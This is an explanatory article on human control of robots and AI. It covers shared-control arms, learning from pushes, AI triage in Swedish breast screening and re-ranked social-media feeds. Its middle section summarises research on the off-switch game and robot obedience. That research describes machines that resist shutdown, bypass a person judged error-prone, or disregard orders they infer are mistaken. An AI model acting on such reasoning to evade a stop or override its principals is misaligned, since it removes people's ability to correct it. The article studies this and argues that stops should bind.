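People who reported more agency also tended to take longer paths to the can (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues treat a shorter path as better performance, so they describe a possible trade-off between performance and felt control. But the correlation pools all five levels of α, and with more help the path gets straighter and the person feels less in control. The correlation therefore does not show that feeling more in control makes anyone steer worse at a given level of help. Some people at the higher levels took nearly the shortest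 path and still gave an average agency rating above the neutral point.

Participants also compared pairs of movements and said which had involved more help. When α differed by 0.1, most thought the levels were equal, but at 0.2 more than half answered correctly. A controller that raised its share in small enough steps might therefore take over much of the steering before anyone noticed. However, the experiment compared separate movements, not changes within one.

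### A dial that started at 0.5

In the second part of the study, people could set α with the dial while they grasped a thin bottle or lifted a golf ball off a tee. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter. Each of the 24 people completed eight trials, for a total of 192.

People didn't move the dial during the movement in 66.7% of the trials, and they changed α by a noticeable amount in only 15.6%. Similarly, people in the gearbox experiment mostly chose a speed and kept it. Adjusting the dial while steering takes attention, and Collier and colleagues think this may have discouraged people from doing it.

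The dial returned to 0.5 before every trial, and the average setting was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6% of trials. It was around 1 in 20.3% and at 0 in 4.7%. We can't tell how many people wanted equal control and how many just left the dial alone. They could also set the dial before a trial began, so they may have chosen a setting even if they didn't change it during the trial. Starting different people at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would help separate preference from habit. If their final settings differed in the same way, the default would be strongly influencing their choices.

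Collier and colleagues chose 0.5 to avoid steering people towards either extreme, but when the person's and robot's commands are equally strong and perpendicular, this setting turns the arm 45 degrees from where the person wants to go. In a workplace, whoever sets the default would probably have more influence over α than the people who use the dial.

More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and Collier and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to disabled people, who might experience agency differently. They describe an earlier study by D.-J. Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm over three weeks. Full automation took much less effort, but at the end users were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

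### Asking people, timing them or measuring an angle

Questionnaires like the one above measure a person's judgement of agency, which is what she concludes when asked whether she was in control. Intentional binding is the perceived shortening of the interval between one's own act and its result, and it is meant to capture the more immediate feeling of being in control. If someone estimates 200 milliseconds between a key press and a tone when she pressed the key herself, and 240 when a machine pressed it, the binding effect is 40 milliseconds.

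Of the five binding studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed, three asked people to estimate the time directly and two had them report the position of a rotating clock hand. The method doesn't require people to reflect on whether they were in control, so their opinion of the robot may influence the answer less. But it needs an action and an effect with clear timing, and steering a robot arm by joystick is continuous. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also cites research that questions whether such indirect measures predict how people fare with a technology.

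Neither method can easily run while someone is working, so Collier and colleagues propose monitoring a "disagreement angle" instead. This is the angle between the command the person gives and the one the arm carries out, which in the example with perpendicular commands is 18, 45 or 72 degrees. It can be calculated as:

θ = arctan2(|output × human|, output · human)

The first term inside the brackets is the size of the cross product of the two commands, and the second is their dot product. A controller could calculate the angle continuously and reduce α whenever the angle became too large.

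The idea comes from the comparator model in psychology, which holds that people predict the result of an action and feel less agency when the actual result doesn't match. In the experiment, larger average angles went with lower ratings of agency. But the angle is supposed to represent the immediate feeling of agency, which is what the comparator model explains, and the experiment compared it with people's judgements of agency instead. The level of α could also explain much of the relationship, since raising it increases the angle and lowers the ratings.

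A small angle can also be misleading, because someone who gives up and pushes the joystick wherever the arm is already going will produce almost no disagreement. The angle is therefore more useful for warning of a problem than for showing that there isn't one.

### Who programmed the robot?

Blending concerns who controls a movement while it happens. Yang and colleagues asked how much it matters who decided beforehand what the robot should do. They surveyed 21 people at an American university about four versions of a household robot. Respondents saw a short video of the robot and a description of each version, then rated how much control, choice and responsibility, among other things, they would expect to have. The respondents did not use a robot, and none of the versions blended commands.

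Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. It predicts a rating of 3.365 on a five-point scale for a robot that the user controls directly. The prediction falls by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it. When both apply, the model subtracts both amounts and adds back 0.980.

| Robot | Who programs or operates it | Predicted sense of agency (1 to 5) |
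|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
| User-programmed, acts autonomously | The user, by demonstration | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remotely operated | A hired professional | 1.4 |

The third party's involvement mattered more than the robot's autonomy. The model's interaction term adds back 0.980 because the two losses overlap. Without it, the prediction for the fully autonomous robot would be 0.5, below the bottom of the scale. Once a third party was involved, respondents expected about the same agency whether a manufacturer had written the program or a professional was steering the robot at the time.

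Respondents expected to keep much of their agency if they programmed the robot themselves, although 2.5 is still below the midpoint of the scale. Part of this advantage may have come from other differences between the robots. Respondents read that users could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller, and that the fully autonomous robot might do some chores without a command. They may have valued being able to step in, or disliked the unrequested chores, as much as they valued doing the programming.

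Respondents who trusted the third party gave ratings 1.25 points higher, which would bring the remotely operated robot up to 2.6, about level with the user-programmed one. People mostly preferred one of the autonomous robots for watering plants or fetching the mail, but they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves for higher-stakes tasks, such as fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Some ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted that they could operate it well, a sensible concern because teleoperation can be hard.

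In a factory, the closest equivalent to the third party is an outside integrator who programs the cobot. A household survey can't show how workers would react, but its results fit the experience of the small parts maker in Michigan that taught its own staff to program its cobots. A worker who had demonstrated the arm's movements herself might feel more control over it, even if she never touched the joystick during a shift.

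### Mixed findings on robots and agency

The wider evidence doesn't show that robots always weaken the sense of agency. Glawe and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, grouped the findings by possible influences, such as how a robot communicates or how human it looks, and found no clear trend in any group. Their review excluded robots that need a human operator, so it complements the joystick experiments but can't confirm them.

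In one experiment, people had a stronger sense of agency when they watched a robotic hand perform an action similar to their own. In another, people had a stronger sense of agency when they worked with a person or a human-like robot than with a simple motor. Their sense of agency was the same whether a robot or a person gave them instructions, and it was highest when they received no instructions.

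Small design choices could also affect people's sense of agency. In one experiment with delivery robots, people felt more agency when a display showed the robot's upcoming path and less when it showed the path they were expected to take. They felt pressure to follow that path, though nobody had told them to. A robot arm that displayed its own next movement might therefore have a different effect from one that displayed where the worker's hand should go.

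Part of the inconsistency comes from how researchers measure agency. Some studies asked a single question about control, one also asked about free will and responsibility, and others used only the perceived length of an interval. Most of the experiments were also short, so they provide little evidence of how someone would feel after months with the same robot.

### Feeling in control and being in control

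Help can even increase the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several experiments that found this, including one by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017). According to that paper's title, people credited themselves with the improvement that assistance had produced, even though they knew about the assistance. Glawe and colleagues mention research on computer interfaces in which help increased the sense of agency up to a point, after which more help was counterproductive.

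These results can be reconciled with the decline Collier and colleagues found. If people judge an action by whether it achieved what they wanted, help that improves the outcome should make them feel more in control. If they judge it by whether the machine followed each command, help that visibly changes the path should make them feel less in control. Which standard matters more may depend on the task and how noticeable the help is.

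Felt control is weak evidence of actual control because it can rise when the machine does well, even if the person contributed little. In the grasping task with the hidden target, average control ratings were 4.06 for the assistance that worked against people and 4.67 for the assistance that helped them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of trust and frustration differed much more clearly between the two forms of assistance.

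The sense of agency still matters in itself, and Collier and colleagues warn that people may abandon devices that take away too much of it. But a factory that wants to know whether its workers can actually steer a shared arm needs a different test. It could ask a worker to change her destination halfway through a movement, then time how long the arm takes to follow. Some of the new destinations should be missing from the software's list.

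## How should a machine respond when a person corrects or stops it?

Suppose the arm at the bench carries each part higher than the worker likes, so she pushes it down by hand. The controller could resist and keep the arm on its path. It could yield while she pushes, then return to the old path when she lets go. Or it could treat the push as evidence that she wants a lower path, and keep the arm low afterwards.

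According to *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), robots most commonly respond to a push by yielding and then returning to their planned path. Under this approach, called impedance control, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to that path. A worker can move the arm safely but has to keep pushing because the plan hasn't changed. Shared control, which blends the worker's commands with the robot's, has the same drawback. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that it corrects a movement only temporarily because the robot learns nothing from the correction.

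### Learning from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how an arm could learn from the push while still doing the task. Their robot describes every possible path by a few features, such as how close it stays to the table. Each feature has a weight, and the robot follows the path with the highest weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the controller does the following:

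1. It estimates the path she wants by bending the planned path in the direction of her push.
2. It calculates the features of both paths.
3. It adjusts each weight: new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on her path − feature on the planned path).
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it until she pushes again.

Here is one update with two features, each scored from 0 to 1, and a learning rate of 0.5.

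| Feature | Planned path | Her path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the bench | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Distance from the worker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the old weights, the planned path scored 0.46 and hers 0.44. With the new weights, the planned path scores 0.44 and hers 0.52, so the arm switches to a path like hers. The weights apply to the whole task, so if she lowers the arm over one bench, it also stays lower over the next.

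Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm started with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, people pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, which returned the arm to its old path. The learning arm also came closer to the path they were supposed to teach it. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10 out of 7, against 1.70 for impedance control.

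However, participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable. One said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode". This is a drawback when a nearby worker has to anticipate the arm's movements. Losey and colleagues keep some of the spring's resistance so that a person can feel where the arm now plans to go and whether to push again.

The test was also easy, because all ten people had technical backgrounds and the researchers gave the robot exactly the features it needed. The method doesn't cover preferences about timing, so a worker with a sore wrist could teach the arm to move lower but not to slow down. Bajcsy and colleagues also leave open when a lesson should carry over to new tasks. In a factory, someone would have to decide whether the arm keeps one worker's preferences when the next shift arrives.

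### When a push teaches the wrong thing

In the example, the worker's push lowered the arm but also pulled it towards her, so the robot reduced the weight it gives to its distance from her. If she only meant to lower the arm, the robot has wrongly learned that this distance matters less to her. Its next path may pass closer to her than she likes, though still within the safety limits.

Losey and colleagues reduced this problem by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness to the bench would still rise to 0.4, but the weight on distance from the worker would stay at 0.5. They simulated a person whose pushes tended to drag the arm towards her own body. On average, she had to correct the arm during 3.56 time steps with this rule, and during 5.24 when every weight changed at once.

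Results with 12 people were mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot learned more accurately by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the angle but left the height less accurate. Participants reported having less to undo with the rule.

A person may also push a robot to correct something it has no feature to represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that could learn only how much distance from the table mattered. When people turned its cup upright, they also moved its arm slightly up or down. The robot responded by changing the weight it gave to distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate.

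Their remedy is to check how efficient the push was. The software calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and its confidence in its reading of the push is proportional to:

1 / (push² − smallest push²)

This resembles the score Zurek and colleagues used for joystick commands. Suppose a push of 3 units is enough to lower the arm. If the worker pushes almost straight down with 3.2 units, the difference in the brackets is 1.24. If she pushes mostly sideways with 5 units, the difference is 16, so confidence is about 13 times lower and the robot learns much less from the push.

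In a study with 12 people, this reduced false learning when a correction concerned an unknown feature. The robot still couldn't learn what people wanted, but it did less damage to what it already had right. There was no significant difference when the feature was known.

The check fails when a feature the robot lacks correlates with one it has. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, some people's routes avoided both, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop. It would then keep the cup away from the laptop instead of the person, and the mistake might only show when somebody moved the laptop.

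More evidence can help a robot work out why a person corrected it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* proposes interpreting several pushes together. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people can also correct a robot by moving the objects around it. A worker who keeps shifting a tray out of the arm's way may be showing the robot something that is hard to express by pushing it.

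### The off-switch game

A person who stops a machine wants it to do nothing, unlike a person who corrects it by pushing it lower. A machine designed to maximise a score may have a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't score while it is off. Engineers can design a cobot's stop circuit so that the software can't interfere with it. The problem is more serious for machines that can get around such barriers, but any software that can either ask a person first or go ahead faces a similar choice.

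*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain how much a particular action would benefit her. She knows what the action is worth to her. The machine can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

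- Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action only when it would be harmful.

Deferring is best because her decision contains information that the machine lacks. But suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. Once e exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 that the machine gets by acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let its toddler passenger switch it off on the way to preschool.

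### Does uncertainty make a machine defer?

The example shows that a machine's uncertainty about what a person wants isn't enough to make it accept correction, although people sometimes take the game to show that it is. If p is the machine's probability that the action is good and e is the probability that the person is wrong, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Acting is therefore better whenever e is greater than 1 − p, that is, whenever the person's probability of being wrong exceeds the machine's probability that the action is bad.

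| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

In the last row, the machine is still uncertain but bypasses a person who is right nine times out of ten. She benefits on average if its 95% estimate is accurate, but if it is overconfident, the same calculation leads it to remove her control when she needs it most. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar point for people of limited rationality. It shows that a machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch working, but not that uncertainty is enough.

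A constant error rate is a simplification. In the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, people err less when more is at stake, so someone who errs 12% of the time when two options differ in value by 10 would err 45% of the time when they differ by 1. This favours deferring to people on serious matters, provided they judge those better, which a toddler or a worker who has just had a fright might not.

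Designers could make a machine more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful because it gets worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss grows with the number of possible actions. They acknowledge that in their game the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision whether to switch it off. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

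### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives many orders over time. A single order may be a mistake, but a long series can reveal what the person is trying to achieve, so the robot uses the orders to estimate how much weight she gives various features. It then takes the action that scores best by that estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

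If a robot has a correct model of a person who sometimes gives the wrong order, it provably does better on average by making the best use of her orders than by always obeying them. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

The argument depends on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

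One of their examples shows how a robot can disregard an order. Suppose it scores three speeds by a weighted sum of two features, whose values are (−1, −1) for slow, (0, 0) for medium and (1, 1) for fast. Whatever the weights, either slow or fast will score at least as well as medium, so the robot will never obey an order for medium speed except in a tie. A worker might want medium speed because it is the fastest her wrist can tolerate, but the robot has no feature for her wrist, so it treats her order as a mistake.

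Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period, such as the first ten orders, in which the robot always obeys while checking whether its model can explain the person's orders. If the model can't explain them, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

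### Why a stop should bind anyway

Someone who accepts all of this could still object that the machine should obey a stop whatever it infers, because people need the stop most when the machine's model is wrong. Suppose a worker presses it because the arm has caught her sleeve. If the software's model doesn't represent sleeves, it may calculate that she has made a mistake, and she can't give it ten more orders to correct the model.

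Ignoring a necessary stop is also much worse than making a needless one, since the first may injure the worker and the second may waste half a minute. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the machine should stop unless the chance that the stop is necessary is below about 1 in 10,000. A machine that estimated the harms and probabilities accurately would therefore almost always comply. But the accuracy of those estimates is in doubt, and an unconditional rule to stop doesn't depend on them. Such a rule is also easier for engineers to test and for the worker to rely on.

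Some people, such as a toddler in a car, shouldn't have a stop switch, and stopping can itself be dangerous. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a bench leaves that person trapped. Designers can deal with both problems in advance by deciding who can reach the switch and what the machine does when someone presses it, as they already do for safety-rated stops. The machine then doesn't have to judge whether the person meant to stop it.

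A robot that must always obey a stop command need not obey every other order. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe orders, describes a supervisor asking a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, express concern and refuse, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The benchmark includes a robot that always complies, to measure the harm of blind obedience. Refusing to lift the crate leaves the robot where it is, so the case for allowing that refusal doesn't justify letting a robot ignore a stop command and keep moving.

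A correction of preference, such as a push to lower the arm, is different because here interpretation is the point. If the robot misreads it, the worker can usually push again. The two kinds of intervention call for different rules:

| | Safety stop | Correction of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Go to the state the designers chose | Yield, then adjust the path |
| Role of inference | None in deciding whether to comply | Works out what the person wants changed |
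| Who may do it | Anyone in the shared space | People whose preferences should count for this task |
| What it may change | Whether the machine moves | Only choices within the safety limits |

Some contacts are ambiguous. A hard shove could mean "lower" or "get off my hand", so a robot arm should stop first and interpret the shove later, if at all. Even if a worker pushes the arm to bring it closer, it should never learn from those pushes to ignore its minimum distance.

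A robot that learns from being stopped could also learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that, with some learning methods and limits on how often people interrupt, a machine can learn the same best behaviour it would have learned without interruptions.

### Keeping a person's options open

Another approach tries to help people without guessing their goals, by keeping many outcomes within their reach. Its central measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. A person's empowerment is the channel capacity between her actions and the later state of her surroundings:

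empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is her action, S is the later state, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits we learn about the state by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the probabilities she could assign to the available actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results she can bring about.

A worker who can put a part in any of four trays has 2 bits of empowerment over where it goes. If the robot arm blocks two of the trays, she has 1 bit. If the arm moves the part to the same tray whatever she does, she has none.

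The same measure gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. With a working switch, the worker can bring about two outcomes, so the measure is 1 bit. If the machine disables the switch, it falls to 0. This loss does not depend on how confident the machine is or how often the worker errs, whereas in the off-switch game the machine's confidence and the worker's errors could both justify bypassing her. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a broader measure of human power, and its objective is meant to give AI systems incentives to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes.

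*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that complete a person's text or code. Its method, Empower, takes text that people have already written, finds the longest continuation whose probability under a language model is above a threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest only that much. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.81, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.32, so the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

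The programmer doesn't have to write the routine code and reaches the next real decision sooner. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper bound on a continuation's empowerment. But predictable text isn't always what someone would choose on reflection. If most programmers make the same careless choice, the assistant will make it too, instead of leaving the decision to the programmer.

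A different problem arises when a machine's actions affect several people, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) suggests. An arm that moves aside to give one worker access to all four trays might block her colleague's access. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining people's power fairly across individuals and over time. Its measure can also account for what people know about the machine's actions and how well they reason, so it need not count an option a worker doesn't know she has. But the machine still needs a model of how people with particular goals behave and how their surroundings respond. That model could omit the sleeve or the sore wrist, just as a model of preferences could.

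Empowerment also counts outcomes regardless of their value. A choice of eight trays for identical screws gives a worker 3 bits, while a working stop button gives her only 1. Finishing a job often closes off options, so an arm that maximised her options would have a reason to refuse her instruction to glue a housing shut, since she could no longer change what is inside.

Empowerment is therefore more convincing as a limit on a helpful machine than as its only goal. The arm could learn from the worker's pushes how high to carry the parts, and it could glue the housing when she asks, but it would never take a path that blocks her way to the stop button.

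## How does an AI that filters information shape a decision before a person makes it?

Filtering software selects or orders what a person sees before that person judges anything. The person still formally makes the choice, but may lose options without noticing, because nobody can choose a case, a document or a message that never reaches them. By contrast, a worker can see that a robot arm has blocked two of her four trays.

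Often people couldn't do the work without some kind of filter. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in breast screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, and there are too few radiologists. In a Swedish trial, radiologists working without AI made 109,692 readings to find 262 cancers, about 419 for each. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports an average reading time of 59 seconds. At that rate, finding one cancer would take almost seven hours of reading. People who can't look closely at everything already filter by skimming or skipping some of it, so the realistic choice is usually between one filter and another.

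### From the full set to the screen

A reviewer who relies on a filter can't weigh anything the filter did not collect. In *Prospective evaluation*, software flagged mammograms for an extra check, and senior readers dismissed more than half of them after looking at the women's earlier images, which the software could not use. A reviewer with only the software's inputs would have had less reason to disagree with it.

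The filter then scores each item. A score compresses many features into one number, so the reviewer can't tell which features raised it or how much each one counted. Two patients with the same score may have it for different reasons.

The system then applies a threshold or a ranking. A threshold removes every case that scores below it, including those that only just missed it. A ranking keeps every case but may put some so far down that nobody reaches them in time, as happened to the overlooked pneumothoraces in the Hamburg simulation. Either way, somebody has already decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, and the reviewer sees only the result.

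Some filters also summarise. A doctor who reads a three-line summary of a forty-page patient record can question what the summary says, but she can't tell from it that an allergy was left out. A summary may also drop the words that marked a finding as doubtful.

Finally, the software displays what is left. Position, colour and labels affect where she looks first and what she expects to find. If the list shows a risk score beside a patient's name, she can still examine the whole image, but she does so already knowing the score.

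### The cases nobody sees

Suppose 10,000 cases come in and 100 of them matter. A filter with 90% sensitivity shows a reviewer 1,000 cases, including 90 of the 100 that matter.

| | Cases that matter | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Hidden | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |

No reviewer, however skilled, can find the ten important cases among the 9,000 that the filter hides. If the filter shows her 90% of the important cases and she recognises 95% of those, together they find 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the total. Training her better could raise that to at most 90%. The filter's supplier could still truthfully say that 99.9% of the hidden cases were unimportant.

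The only way to learn about the hidden cases is to look at some of them. A random audit of 900 finds one important case on average, and about 35% of such audits find none. At 80% sensitivity, the filter would hide 20 important cases and an audit would find two on average, but about 39% of audits would find one or none. A single audit of this size therefore gives little evidence of whether the filter misses a tenth of the important cases or a fifth.

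Real screening data are close to these invented numbers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports the scores that two versions of one program assigned to 117,709 mammography examinations. The older version gave 80,136 of them a low score (1 to 7 out of 10), and 93 of those involved cancer, about one in 862. Of the 93, 61 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds because the last screening missed them or they were not yet there to find. An auditor looking at the same images might also miss many of these cancers.

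Radiologists had found the other 32 cancers at screening, so a filter that hid every low-scoring image would have hidden cancers that people could see. An audit would have to check about 2,500 hidden images to find one of these on average, which would take 41 hours at 59 seconds per image.

The newer version gave low scores to almost the same number of examinations, 80,483, but these examinations included only 10 of the cancers found at screening, and 67 interval cancers. A software update can change which patients a filter hides even if the threshold stays the same.

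### AI triage in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence on letting AI decide how much attention each case gets comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. With AI, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

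The software did not hide any woman's images completely. It rationed second opinions, since it determined whose images another radiologist would see.

The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. A separate label identified roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. The radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

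*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
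| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom nobody recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, a saving of nearly 800 hours at 59 seconds per reading. The trial also met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in these cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the evidence for a reduction is weak.

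Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval rates work out to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the others, perhaps at a later stage, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which is reassuring because an increase would have suggested overdiagnosis.

Results from routine use are consistent with this, though neither programme assigned women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the detection rate in Germany was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. It also reports that the rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while reading work fell by a third.

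MASAI therefore supports letting software decide which images need a second reader, but it doesn't show that software could decide which need no reader. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### What MASAI says about the radiologists

The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest group, even though their instructions favoured recall. They also recalled 169 women in the AI group because of reported symptoms, which the software could not have found in an image.

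But the display was meant to influence them. Hernström and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows that it is more common among high scores should overlook less. The same bias could make her less likely to notice the rare cancer in a low-scoring image, and she is now the only person looking at it. (People may also follow a score merely because it is on the screen, or lose skill by relying on it, but those are different problems from never seeing a case.)

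The published outcomes cover cancers and workload, but not whether the radiologists felt in control of their work, agreed with the thresholds or could have changed them. The program's settings were meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. As a result, fewer women got a second reader than the settings implied, and no radiologist on shift had chosen how many would. Finding out how clinicians experience such arrangements requires asking them. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* draws on interviews with staff, held alongside a trial of AI triage for chest X-rays.

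### Re-ranking a social media feed

A language model can rank text by what it expresses, not just by how many people clicked on it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to re-rank X users' feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. Their browser extension sent each political post to the model, which checked it for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and gave it one point for each attitude it expressed. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with four or more points far down the feed. A post that supported violence but expressed none of the other attitudes would have scored one point and stayed where it was.

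The 1,256 participants who finished the study used X normally for three days. Those in a treatment group then used it with a changed feed for a week. Demoting the posts cut people's exposure to them by 91.2%. Afterwards, these people rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did on a 0-to-100 scale (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment that added such posts, ratings were 2.48 degrees colder. Across all groups, including those with unchanged feeds, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

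A larger and longer experiment found effects of similar size. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the same election. One alternative replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from a politically varied list of sources.

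The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, averaged over the five rankings. An index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very little. The pooled results showed no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. People spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X and 0.37 minutes less on Facebook. Stray and colleagues expect that the effect would be larger if the platforms changed the rankings themselves, partly because the extension did not work on people's phones.

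### Changing what people see and changing what they decide

Both experiments changed what people saw far more than what they thought or did. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts from view, and people's feelings moved by two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no significant change in how often people reposted or liked posts.

Hospitals show a similar difference. The studies of X-ray worklists in Singapore and Hamburg looked at how fast radiologists would report. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, also followed patients through to CT scans and diagnosis, using 93,326 chest X-rays from five NHS trusts in England. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious images to the front of the queue. The median time to a report was 34 hours on those days and 47 on the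 others. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals had too little capacity to act on the faster reports.

How much a filter shapes a decision depends on what else affects that decision. People on X are also influenced by friends, newspapers and long-held opinions, and a CT scan also depends on a scanner being available. In the worked example, the reviewer has no other source of information about the ten important cases, so the filter determines what happens to them by hiding them, even though nobody has made a decision about any of them.

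### Giving people some control over the filter

Designers can return part of this control in several ways, which restore different things.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable threshold | A say in how many false alarms to accept for each case found | Which cases are still hidden |
| Access to the unfiltered set | The ability to look at any case | Whether anyone has a reason to look |
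| Random audit | Knowledge of how much the filter misses | Most of the missed cases themselves |
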